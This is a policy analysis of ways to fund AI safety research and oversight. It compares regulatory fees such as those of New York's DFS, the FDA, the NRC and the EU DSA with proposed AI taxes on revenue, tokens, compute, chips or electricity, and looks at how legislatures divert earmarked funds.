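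The case concerned the same department. From 2008 the legislature used assessments on insurers to fund programmes mostly run by other state agencies. The insurers' trade association claimed that 70% of the money went to such programmes, according to Insurance Journal's *NYIA* (2015). The court still treated the charges as fees, because state employees had sworn that every programme was connected to the department's regulatory purposes and the insurers had not raised a real dispute about those statements. The state's highest court apparently refused a further appeal in June 2017, as New York Court of Appeals' *New York Ins. Ass'n v. State* (2017) records a denial.

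On that reasoning, New York could probably charge developers for research that helps DFS judge their safety claims, but it would first have to amend the RAISE Act, which is worded more narrowly than the department's general assessment law. The state could also divert the money to other uses. Clark upheld six laws that moved more than $89 million in unused assessments into the state's general fund. Insurers normally had a right to a refund or credit, but the legislature had suspended that right before the end of each fiscal year, when it would have become final.

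### The FDA's user fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies fees to review their new medicines since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Congress later added fees for medical devices, generic drugs and other products. In fiscal 2024, all these fees supplied about $3.3 billion of the agency's $7.2 billion budget, or 46%.

For prescription drugs, the statute sets a base amount of fee revenue and adjusts it for inflation and workload. Application fees supply about 20% of the total, and annual fees on approved products supply the rest. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application that relied on clinical data was about $4.7 million, and the annual fee was about $442,000 per product.

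Two funding minimums keep Congress from using the fees to replace its own contribution. The FDA's regular appropriation must at least match its fiscal 1997 level, adjusted for inflation, or the agency must refund the fees. The FDA must also spend at least as much appropriated money on drug review as it did in 1997, also adjusted for inflation. The BRAIN Initiative had no such protection when Congress halved its regular budget in 2023.

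Congress now gives the FDA roughly twice the inflation-adjusted 1997 amount that the first floor requires, so it could cut a great deal before putting the fees at risk. The spending floor is stricter and applies to the executive branch too. When the administration cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in April 2025, former officials warned that the agency might spend too little on drug review to keep its fees.

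The FDA can collect and spend these fees only as far as each year's appropriations act allows. During the autumn 2025 shutdown, it used fees left over from earlier years to keep reviewing drugs, but it could not accept new applications that required a payment.

Congress has renewed the drug fees six times, for five years at a time. The latest renewal became law on September 30, 2022, the day the previous authority expired, and the current cycle ends on September 30, 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates the fee level and a set of performance goals with industry. The agency must send Congress the next agreement by mid-January 2027.

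Drug companies have a strong reason to support renewal. A medicine that sells $1 billion a year brings in about $83 million a month, so approval one month sooner is worth many times the application fee. AI developers have no such incentive in New York, because they do not need DIGIT's approval to release a model. A better-funded office would scrutinize them more closely without speeding up their launches. Developers might still support it for the public trust it could bring, but that is a weaker incentive than earlier sales.

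### Nuclear safety research paid for by reactor owners

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, must recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress exempts. In fiscal 2025 it recovered roughly $800 million of its budget of about $944 million.

The commission charges applicants and licence holders a little over $300 an hour for work on their own cases. It divides the remaining cost among groups of licence holders as annual fees. The annual fee for each operating power reactor is just over $5 million.

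Those annual fees cover general work that no single company ordered, including the NRC's research office, which studies questions such as how reactor materials age and how fuel behaves in an accident. These fees are a closer model for AI safety research than the FDA's application fees. An AI office could divide the cost of developing evaluation methods among all large developers, then bill each company separately for tests of its own models. But the research would have to support regulation, so long-term work with no clear use to the regulator would still need other funding.

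Full recovery can also leave a small group of payers with a large fixed cost. Several reactors closed in the 2010s, so the commission's expenses were spread over fewer of them. In 2019, after the industry complained, Congress capped each reactor's annual fee at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. In 2024 it ordered a lower hourly rate for companies seeking to build advanced reactors, so that fees would not discourage them. Congress must still appropriate the NRC's total budget, and a government shutdown can stop the agency's work once its carried-over money runs out.

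### The EU's supervisory fee and the 2025 rulings

Under the Digital Services Act, its law on illegal content and other online risks, the European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. Each year the European Commission estimates that cost and splits it among the services, mainly according to how many people in the EU use each one. The fees totaled about €45 million in the first round, in 2023, and about €58 million in the second. EU budget rules reserve the revenue for this work, so it is better protected than the FDA's or NRC's fees.

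No company's fee may exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. A company with €10 billion in profit would pay at most €5 million. One that made a loss would pay nothing, however many users it had, and the other companies would have to cover its share. A similar cap would work poorly for frontier AI, because a developer can spend heavily on powerful models for years before it makes a profit. Such a company would still pay if the cap were based on revenue or computing power.

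Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and on September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had established its method for counting users in those decisions. The court held that the method was so essential to calculating the fees that it belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

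The companies therefore won on procedure without ending the fee. New York's DFS can apply this lesson by using its rulemaking power to publish a formula before it sends out bills. If it put the formula only in the invoices, developers could challenge both the amounts and how the department set them.

### A pooled fund for independent evaluators

Private organisations also test AI models, often under contract to the companies that build them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that these contracts give evaluators a reason to go easy on their clients. It cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed.

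Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer would contribute a sum linked to its investment, for example 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so a company could not reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

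At the cited capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Five companies would together provide $50 million to $250 million a year. The low end of that range is less than UK AISI's annual budget, and the high end is about three times that budget.

Capital spending is an awkward base for the fee, however. A developer that rents its computing power reports much of the cost as an operating expense, while the cloud company that owns the data centre reports the investment. The two companies could train equally powerful models and owe very different amounts. Total spending on computing, whether rented or owned, would be a fairer base, though not all companies disclose it.

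Because a shared account isn't enough to ensure independence, the plan also includes eligibility rules for evaluators, secure access to models, regular rotation between companies, and a protected channel for reporting interference. Even then, the largest contributors could threaten to leave if they disliked the results, since contributions would be voluntary unless a law made them compulsory.

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and is funded mainly by a mandatory fee on listed companies and brokers. Its budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve, was about $400 million in 2025. The board needs no annual appropriation, but Congress can still abolish it. The House voted to do so in a 2025 budget reconciliation bill, and the board survived after the Senate parliamentarian found that the provision broke the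 Senate's reconciliation rules. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the AI proposal would go further in separating the evaluator from the client.

### Evidence on capture from the FDA

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Fees might encourage capture by making the agency's jobs depend on the industry's support. The FDA is the best test case because researchers can compare its decisions before and after it began charging fees.

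Reviews became faster. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that safety concerns led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. That difference is small, and since withdrawals are rare, a few drugs could account for it.

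The fee agreements gave the FDA target dates for its decisions. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the two months before a target date were more likely to be withdrawn later, or to need a serious new warning, than drugs approved at other times. They first estimated that the odds of withdrawal were about five and a half times as high, with a confidence interval that ran from slightly raised to more than twenty times as high. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the result with the agency's own records. The researchers corrected their data and maintained that deadlines were linked to safety problems.

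Faster approval also saves lives when the drugs work. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access under the fee programme had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even when they attributed all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew to the programme, they put the loss at about 56,000 years. The comparison omits harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but it is serious evidence against the claim that the fees made patients worse off overall.

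The deadline study is better evidence against rushed decisions than against industry funding itself. A taxpayer-funded agency with the same target dates might have made the same mistakes. But the FDA negotiated those dates with the companies that paid the fees, so the effects of the deadlines and the funding are hard to separate completely.

Companies also influenced the agency's priorities through limits on what the fees could buy. For the first ten years, the law did not let the FDA spend fees on monitoring drugs after approval. Review teams grew while safety monitoring depended on a tighter regular budget. Congress loosened the restriction in 2002 and removed most of the remaining limits in 2007. This is a stronger reason to draft fee laws carefully than to reject fees, since lawmakers can decide from the start that fees will cover monitoring and research.

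New York's design avoids the FDA's most obvious problem, the pressure to rush approvals. DIGIT does not approve models, so it has no approval deadline to meet, and the Act does not require it to negotiate its budget or goals with developers. Pressure is more likely to weaken the office than to rush it, because developers who gain little from its work have a reason to keep it small. A minimum budget in the statute would help, as would publishing the office's findings, which would let outsiders see whether it had been lenient with the companies paying for it.

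### Federal limits on who can charge and spend

CAISI could not bill the whole AI industry under existing federal law. The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 lets agencies charge for services, but the Supreme Court held in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974) that an agency may charge a company for the value of what the company receives, not for the benefit to the general public. In a companion case, the Court ruled that an agency may not spread its general costs over an industry without showing what each company received.

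NIST already charges laboratories for calibrating their instruments. CAISI might similarly charge developers for tests they request. But testing is voluntary, and a fee would give companies another reason not to take part. Charging for tests would also leave general safety research unfunded. A better design would require every large developer to pay whether or not it agreed to testing, and only Congress could authorize that.

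Congress has wide freedom to do so. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld charges on pipeline companies to fund federal safety programmes, and held that Congress may let an agency set such charges whether a court calls them fees or taxes. The legal name therefore matters less at the federal level than it did for New York's insurers. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning real guidance on what it should do and where its power ends.

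The court applied that test in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The case concerned the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural health providers. Telecommunications companies pay a share of their interstate and international revenue into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates that share every quarter. By 2025 it was more than a third.

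The challengers argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress therefore had to set a rate or a maximum amount. The court rejected this by 6 votes to 3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the statute limited the FCC well enough by requiring it to raise what was "sufficient" for the programme and by describing whom the programme should serve and which services it could support. The word "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because the agency may not collect more than the programme needs. The dissenters, led by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought that Congress had given away its power to tax.

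A federal AI fee without a dollar cap could therefore survive in court, provided the statute defined the payers and the work. Congress might tell NIST to recover the reasonable cost of evaluating frontier models and of the research needed to evaluate them. A charge for any AI research that the Commerce Secretary considered useful would be much more vulnerable. Even if the courts accepted an uncapped fee, a formula and a ceiling would help companies predict the charge and make it harder for officials to expand.

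The remaining choice is whether the office can spend the fee without a yearly vote. By default, federal agencies must hand the money they collect to the Treasury. Congress can make an exception, as it has for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and spends its assessments without annual appropriations. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a similar exemption for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. Seven justices agreed that a standing law satisfies the Constitution if it identifies where the money comes from and what the agency can use it for.

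A fee with that exemption would keep funding CAISI through a shutdown, which neither the FDA's nor the NRC's model can guarantee. Appropriators would resist it as they do other mandatory funding, and a later majority could still reduce it. In July 2025, a year after the consumer bureau won in court, Congress used budget reconciliation to cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

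## Taxes and levies on AI companies, tokens and computing power

New York can charge AI developers only for the cost of administering one law. If a government wants the industry to pay for research beyond a regulator's own needs, it has to tax the industry and reserve the revenue by law. The tax base, or the quantity taxed, affects how steady the revenue is and how easily companies can avoid paying. Members of Congress proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, but they intended the money mainly for workers who might lose their jobs to AI.

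### The argument for taxing AI to fund oversight

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to spread its costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for regulation. New AI laws depend on public bodies being able to monitor companies and audit models, but don't fund that work. Faivre and Cen cite CAISI's budget to illustrate the limits of annual appropriations. They argue that a tax on the sector would give oversight a steady source of revenue.

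A tax meant to fund an office can be simpler than one meant to reduce harm. An efficient tax on harm would charge each activity roughly the cost it imposes on other people, and nobody can put a reliable price on the risk of an AI catastrophe. A tax to fund an office only has to raise enough money, so Faivre and Cen would keep the rate as low as that goal allows. They suggest taxing the activities that create the need for oversight, such as large training runs, or taxing profits above a threshold. Like the EU's profit-based cap on supervisory fees, a tax on profits would let unprofitable companies pay nothing. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

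Whether the revenue would be steady depends on the design. Faivre and Cen point to the FDA's tobacco programme, which tobacco companies pay for. Congress fixed the total, which has been $712 million a year since fiscal 2019, and the FDA divides it among companies by market share. But the law does not let the FDA charge makers of e-cigarettes, which became important later and which the agency now also regulates.

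Faivre and Cen concede that revenue won't necessarily reach oversight unless the statute earmarks it, and that earmarking makes the money harder to redirect when needs change. They also accept that companies may pass the tax on to customers, move taxable activity abroad, or restructure to stay below a threshold. Well-funded AI companies could lobby for exemptions, while the people who would benefit from the spending are scattered and harder to organise. Lobbying is probably the most serious problem for a research levy, because exempting a few large companies could remove most of the revenue. The paper doesn't recommend a particular tax or rate, so it supports the principle of funding oversight through taxes more than any specific plan.

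### What a government could tax

Ramzanali's 34 options range from a fee on the water data centres use to a tax on robotaxis. Five tax bases come up most often in proposals to tax AI itself.

| Base | Who would measure it | Who would probably bear the cost | Main way to avoid it | Yield as AI gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | The seller, checked by tax auditors | Customers and the seller's investors | Bundle AI with other products or book sales abroad | Falls unless use grows enough to offset lower prices |
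| Tokens | The AI provider, checked against cloud records | Customers, especially heavy users | Run an open model in-house or change how tokens are counted | Grows with use if the charge is a fixed sum per token |
| Training computation | The developer, checked against cloud records | Developers' investors and later their customers | Train abroad or adapt an existing model | Falls if models need less computation to train |
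| Chips | The seller or customs officials | Data-centre owners and the developers who rent from them | Install the chips abroad | Follows construction of data centres, so it can swing widely |
| Data-centre electricity | The utility, by meter | Data-centre owners and their customers | Build elsewhere or generate power on site | Follows power use, whatever AI costs |

Governments have more experience taxing revenue than taxing tokens or computing power. Since 2020 the United Kingdom has charged a 2% digital services tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raised £358 million in its first year, about 30% more than the government had forecast, and five companies paid roughly 90% of it. Amazon responded by raising its fees for British sellers by 2%, and Google added a 2% surcharge to advertisements shown in the country,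 so other businesses bore much of the cost, at least at first. The tax funds general public spending.

AI revenue is harder to define when a company doesn't sell AI separately. A search company, for example, may add AI answers to a free product that earns money through advertising. The law would need a rule for how much of that advertising revenue counts as AI revenue, and companies would have good reason to argue for a small share.

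A token is a unit of text that a model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. A government could tax tokens by charging a fixed sum for each million, or by taking a percentage of what they sell for, which is in effect a tax on revenue.

Suppose a provider sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, for $1 billion in revenue. A levy of 0.1% of revenue and a charge of 1 cent per million tokens would each raise $1 million. As prices fall and use grows, the token charge would raise increasingly more than the revenue levy.

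| | At the start | Use triples, price halves | Use triples, price falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| Yield of a 0.1% revenue levy | $1 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Yield of 1 cent per million tokens | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Per-token charge as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

The fixed charge protects the research budget but takes a growing share of the company's revenue as token prices fall. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years, and warns that a fixed charge could become confiscatory. After one such year, the 1-cent charge would equal 20% of the price. But estimates that large usually track the cost of a fixed level of performance. Many customers move to newer models instead of buying last year's performance for less, so the average price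 they pay falls much more slowly.

Training computation is more closely connected to frontier risk, and some laws already use it to define which developers they cover, but it is a narrow tax base. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 400 trillion useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $140 million, and a 1% tax would raise only $1.4 million. Revenue could also drop sharply in a year with few large runs, because developers train their largest models irregularly. According to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, the base also shrinks as training becomes more efficient. So far it hasn't shrunk overall, because developers have used efficiency gains to train larger models.

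Chips are easier to count than tokens, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But a company pays for a chip once and uses it for years, so tax revenue would peak during a construction boom and fall soon after. A company that designs its own chips may never sell them, so the tax authority would have no market price to use. The US Constitution also prohibits taxes on exports, so a federal chip tax would mostly have to fall on domestic sales and imports.

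Electricity is the easiest of the five to measure. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023. A charge of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, around 1% of a typical industrial price, would have raised $176 million. But much of that electricity powered email, video and other services unrelated to frontier AI. Utility meters can't distinguish between these uses, so an electricity levy to fund safety research would charge many companies that don't contribute to the risks being studied.

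Revenue from selling frontier models is probably the best starting point for a levy to fund safety research. Tax authorities know how to audit it, and it grows if the industry grows. The levy's yield could still fall quickly in a price war or a recession, so the research programme would need a reserve, or the government would need to be able to adjust the rate.

### Token taxes and the audit problem

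Irwin, Wu and Barez make the most detailed technical case for a token tax in *Position* (2026). They are mainly concerned that AI will replace workers and leave governments with less revenue from income and payroll taxes. They define the tax as a percentage added to the price of tokens at the point of sale. The country where the customer uses the model would collect it, even if the model runs on computers elsewhere, so countries without large AI companies would receive a share of the revenue.

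A dishonest provider could cheat in both directions, overcharging customers while reporting fewer tokens to the government. Many models also generate hidden reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but never sees. The same text can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, and a provider might secretly run a cheaper model than the one the customer requested. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the numbers in up to three steps:

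1. **Check the records from outside.** The cloud company compares the provider's reported token count with its own usage logs, without looking inside the model.
2. **Apply a standard charge.** If that check fails, the provider pays a rate based on the average number of tokens for that type of model and language. The idea comes from the way Norway taxes oil.
3. **Inspect the model.** If the standard charge doesn't work either, an auditor gets access to the internal process that generated the tokens.

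The paper acknowledges that the first two steps are unsolved research problems, so an auditor today would have to start with the third. Companies are likely to resist giving the access this requires, because it could expose trade secrets. The outside check is also weaker when one company owns both the model and the cloud service. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to that company, but it would then be checking its own figures.

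If the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, some of this auditing is unnecessary, because an ordinary tax auditor can check invoices without counting tokens. The count matters mainly when no sale sets a price, such as when a company gives tokens away, uses them internally or includes them in a larger product. A small research levy could exempt free and internal use, which would lose some revenue but avoid most of the technical problem.

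Companies that run open models on their own hardware are harder to tax. They may not buy tokens at all, so no provider or cloud company would have a record of their use. The paper suggests research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how it is being used. Both measures would be expensive for a levy intended to raise perhaps $100 million a year.

Irwin and colleagues accept that higher taxes can reduce innovation and encourage companies to relocate, so they propose exempting small companies and introducing the tax gradually. Critics may also argue that cheaper AI would spread its benefits more widely. Irwin and colleagues reply that governments could delay the tax until AI companies' profits become very large, but the tax would then raise no money for research in the meantime.

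The United States could also retaliate against foreign taxes that fall mainly on American companies. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax just before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks with Washington. The paper recommends that groups of countries act together to make such retaliation harder.

The paper also concedes that computation might be easier to audit than tokens. It defends taxing tokens partly on the grounds that if a model became twice as efficient, a tax on computation would raise half as much for the same output, while a token tax would raise the same amount. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but the paper proposes a percentage tax, which would raise less if the provider passed its savings on through lower prices.

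### Where the money would go under the 2026 US proposals

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the main token-tax bill, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) is to tax AI token usage and create a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, unions, non-profits and others to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

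*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill under which companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they process or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is higher. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and would increase as unemployment rose above that level. A company with $10 billion in taxable sales would owe $300 million under the revenue calculation. It would owe more under the token calculation only if it processed tokens worth over $15 billion, which could happen if it gave many away or used them internally. The token tax would therefore often work as a revenue tax, with the token calculation making it harder to avoid. In an earlier article, Casar proposed measuring computing power alongside tokens to prevent companies from manipulating the token count.

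None of this money is set aside for safety research. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, reports that all the tax revenue would go into a trust fund for the new agency and its grants, with up to 20% available for job training. The bill separately authorizes $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, the same annual sum that H.R. 9363 would authorize for CAISI.

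If the bill's 3% rate applied to $135 billion of sales, it would raise about $4 billion a year. Amending the bill to set aside 2.5% of that for research would cover the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed for CAISI.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill in September to create an AI Horizon Fund. Taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI usage and AI companies' "excess profits" would pay for the fund, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Congress would start it with a $30 billion appropriation, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time. The money would support small businesses, paid routes into jobs that depend on human judgement, and unemployment benefits worth at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks.

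The purposes of Kelly's fund include "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence". A council of AI experts would oversee the fund and might interpret this purpose to cover some safety work. But none of the programmes Roll Call describes is for safety research, and such a broad purpose doesn't guarantee it any money. Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it.

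Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an excise tax on data centres' energy use in a May 2026 article for *Time*. She connected it to wider tax reforms, including a wealth tax. Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* quotes her plans for the money, which cover universal health care, free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance, but not safety research.

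Other Democrats have similar priorities. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Ron Wyden wants to use some of the revenue from a new excise tax to help workers displaced by AI. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would tie a temporary fund for workers to AI infrastructure instead of taxing AI use. Senator Bernie Sanders would use a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public wealth fund.

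Proposals for a levy specifically to fund AI safety research are very rare. No bill before the US Congress or the UK Parliament appears to contain one. The EU charges large platforms for supervision under its Digital Services Act, but its AI Act includes no equivalent charge on AI developers. Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund would pay for independent evaluations, but developers would join it voluntarily. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a spending target rather than a tax.

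### The insurance fee behind an American research institute

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) funds studies that compare medical treatments, such as surgery and physical therapy for the same back condition. Congress created it in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 as an independent non-profit. Health insurers, and employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly, help fund it through a yearly charge for each person they cover. This charge, which the law calls a fee, is an earmarked levy because the payers don't get a service or a licence in return.

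The charge began at $1 a person and doubled in its second year. Since then it has risen with national health spending, reaching $3.47 for insurance plan years that ended between October 2024 and September 2025. Insurers count their members by one of several approved methods and report the total on a federal tax form. A headcount is much steadier than revenue, and the annual adjustment keeps inflation from eroding the charge's value.

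The money goes into a trust fund, along with a yearly contribution from general taxes. Congress set the contribution amounts in law in advance, rising from roughly $275 million in fiscal 2020 to about $400 million in 2029. PCORI receives 80% of the fund. The Department of Health and Human Services gets the other 20%, mostly to help doctors and patients use the research and to train researchers. PCORI needs no new appropriation, so it can keep paying for studies during a government shutdown.

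The charge's main weakness is its expiry date. Congress first authorized it only for plan years ending before October 2019. That December, Congress extended it to plan years ending before October 2029, including those that had ended since the first authorization expired. Some employers had assumed the charge was over and hadn't counted their members, so the tax authorities had to relax the counting rules for a year.

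Congress also limited what PCORI could do with its findings. Some people feared the government would use the research to deny expensive care, so the law prohibits PCORI from setting a maximum cost for each year of healthy life that a treatment adds. The companies that pay have seats on the board but cannot control it, because doctors, patients, researchers and public officials also have seats. The head of the Government Accountability Office appoints most of the board's members.

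An AI levy could copy most of this design, including the automatic spending authority and the mixed board. Charging by headcount would be harder to copy because usage varies so much between customers. An AI company might serve ten million people who ask occasional questions and a thousand engineers who run software agents all day, and the engineers could account for more of its income and computing. Revenue reflects that difference better than headcount does, although it is less stable.

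### The British gambling levy

Before April 2025, British gambling companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm as a condition of their licences. No rule set a minimum, and some companies gave as little as £1 a year. By the time this system ended, contributions came to around £50 million a year, most of it through the charity GambleAware. Some researchers refused the money because they didn't want to depend on the industry they were studying.

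The Gambling Act of 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a compulsory levy on gambling companies, but no government used it for two decades. The present levy charges companies between 0.1% and 1.1% of gross gambling yield, roughly the money customers lose. Most online companies pay the top rate, while betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%.

The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, roughly twice as much as the donations. Of this, 20% is for research, 30% for prevention and 50% for treatment. The research share is about £20 million, or a third of UK AISI's yearly budget. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, awards most of that share, so gambling companies no longer have a say in which researchers receive their money.

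The 2005 Act limits the money to gambling harms and the aims of gambling regulation, but government policy sets the split between research and the other uses. A minister could therefore cut the research share more easily than redirect the whole levy to something unrelated. The government has also promised a review by 2030. PCORI's share is better protected because Congress wrote it into law.

The AI industry's donations are voluntary, as donations were under the old British system. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped start an AI Safety Fund in 2023, with just over $10 million from companies and philanthropists. These companies can give more or stop giving, and a competitor that gives nothing benefits equally from any research that makes AI more trustworthy. A compulsory levy would make competitors contribute at the same rate. The British case suggests that legislators should include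 a start date when they write the power to impose a levy, since ministers can leave an optional power unused for twenty years.

### What a 0.1% levy would raise

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A 0.1% levy on their combined revenue of about $135 billion would raise about $135 million a year, over 13 times CAISI's appropriation and about 1.7 times UK AISI's yearly budget.

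Both figures are unaudited run rates, which companies usually calculate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. A fast-growing company's run rate will be well above its revenue for the past year, so a tax on last year's sales would initially raise less than $135 million. Adding Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI would raise more, provided the government could identify their AI revenue and avoid taxing the same revenue twice when one company resells another's model.

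Exempting sales to businesses would make a much bigger difference. Irwin and colleagues favour that exemption, as do the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood in Brookings' *The future of tax policy*. A tax on something businesses use to make other products can build up at each stage of production and discourage them from adopting AI. But if businesses accounted for 70% of sales, the exemption would cut the yield from $135 million to about $40 million. At a rate of 0.1%, taxing businesses would do little damage, so a research levy can reasonably include them.

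The cost to customers would also be small. If a company passed on the whole 0.1% levy, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 2 cents. A business that spends $10 million a year on AI would save $10,000 by switching to an untaxed foreign provider, probably less than the switch would cost. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow its development or push it to other countries. That is a reasonable worry about a tax of several percent, but less so about a levy of 0.1%.

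A research programme also needs predictable funding, and the levy would raise $67.5 million if combined revenue fell by half. A government could guarantee $100 million by fixing that sum in law and letting the rate change each year, as the FCC does for telephone subsidies. The rate would be about 0.074% on $135 billion of sales and 0.148% on half as much. Companies would then pay a higher rate when they could least afford it, so the law would probably need a ceiling on the rate.

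The alternative is to keep the 0.1% rate and save some of the revenue. If the levy raised $135 million a year and the programme spent $100 million, it would have $105 million in reserve after three years, before interest. That would cover a full year of spending without any revenue, though legislators would be tempted to rescind a balance that large.

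## How earmarked money gets diverted

A levy that saves part of its revenue builds up a balance that legislators can take, but they can also weaken the earmark without touching that balance. Legislatures divert or weaken earmarked funding in five main ways: they transfer the money to another account, borrow it and cancel the debt, limit how much of it an agency may spend each year, cut the rate at which it is collected, or use it to replace a programme's ordinary funding. Replacement is harder to detect than a transfer, which appears in the budget, because the only sign may be that the programme's total funding doesn't grow.

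### Transfers and cancelled loans

Connecticut adds a charge to electricity bills to pay for energy efficiency and clean energy. In October 2017, facing a large deficit, its legislature moved about $155 million of this money into the general fund over two years, along with $20 million from the state's carbon auctions. It gave back $10 million the following spring. Customers kept paying the charge. New York had also moved $90 million of its carbon-auction money into its general fund in 2009.

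Transfers can also be small and regular. The federal Crime Victims Fund, which gets most of its money from criminal fines, pays for services such as shelters and counselling. Every year from fiscal 2015 to 2025, $10 million of it went to the Justice Department's inspector general for oversight and audits, a total of $110 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fluctuating Balance of the Crime Victims Fund* (2025). In nine of those years, Congress also sent part of the fund to grants under a separate law on violence against women. Both uses are easy to defend because they are close to the fund's purpose, and related programmes would make similar claims on an AI research levy.

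Lawmakers find it easier to vote for borrowing earmarked money than for taking it outright, because they can promise to repay it. In fiscal 2015, Illinois borrowed about $454 million from earmarked funds and spent it on general expenses. The law required repayment within 18 months, but in mid-2016, after a year without a full budget, the legislature cancelled the debt.

### The spending cap on the Crime Victims Fund

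For its first 15 years, the Crime Victims Fund paid out each year's deposits in the following year. Because fines vary a great deal, Congress capped yearly spending starting in fiscal 2000 to keep the fund a stable source of support, according to the Office for Victims of Crime. For most of the next 15 years, Congress set the cap well below deposits. In 2009, the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay a $1.2 billion fine, almost twice that year's cap.

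The main grant to California, the largest recipient, shows the effect on services. The caps and balances below come from the Office for Victims of Crime, and the grant figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Fiscal year | Spending cap ($ million) | Year-end balance ($ million) | California's grant ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 745 | 11,842 | 51.8 |
| 2015 | 2,361 | 12,130 | 232.7 |
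| 2018 | 4,436 | 9,171 | 396.6 |
| 2024 | 1,353 | 1,499 | 87.1 |

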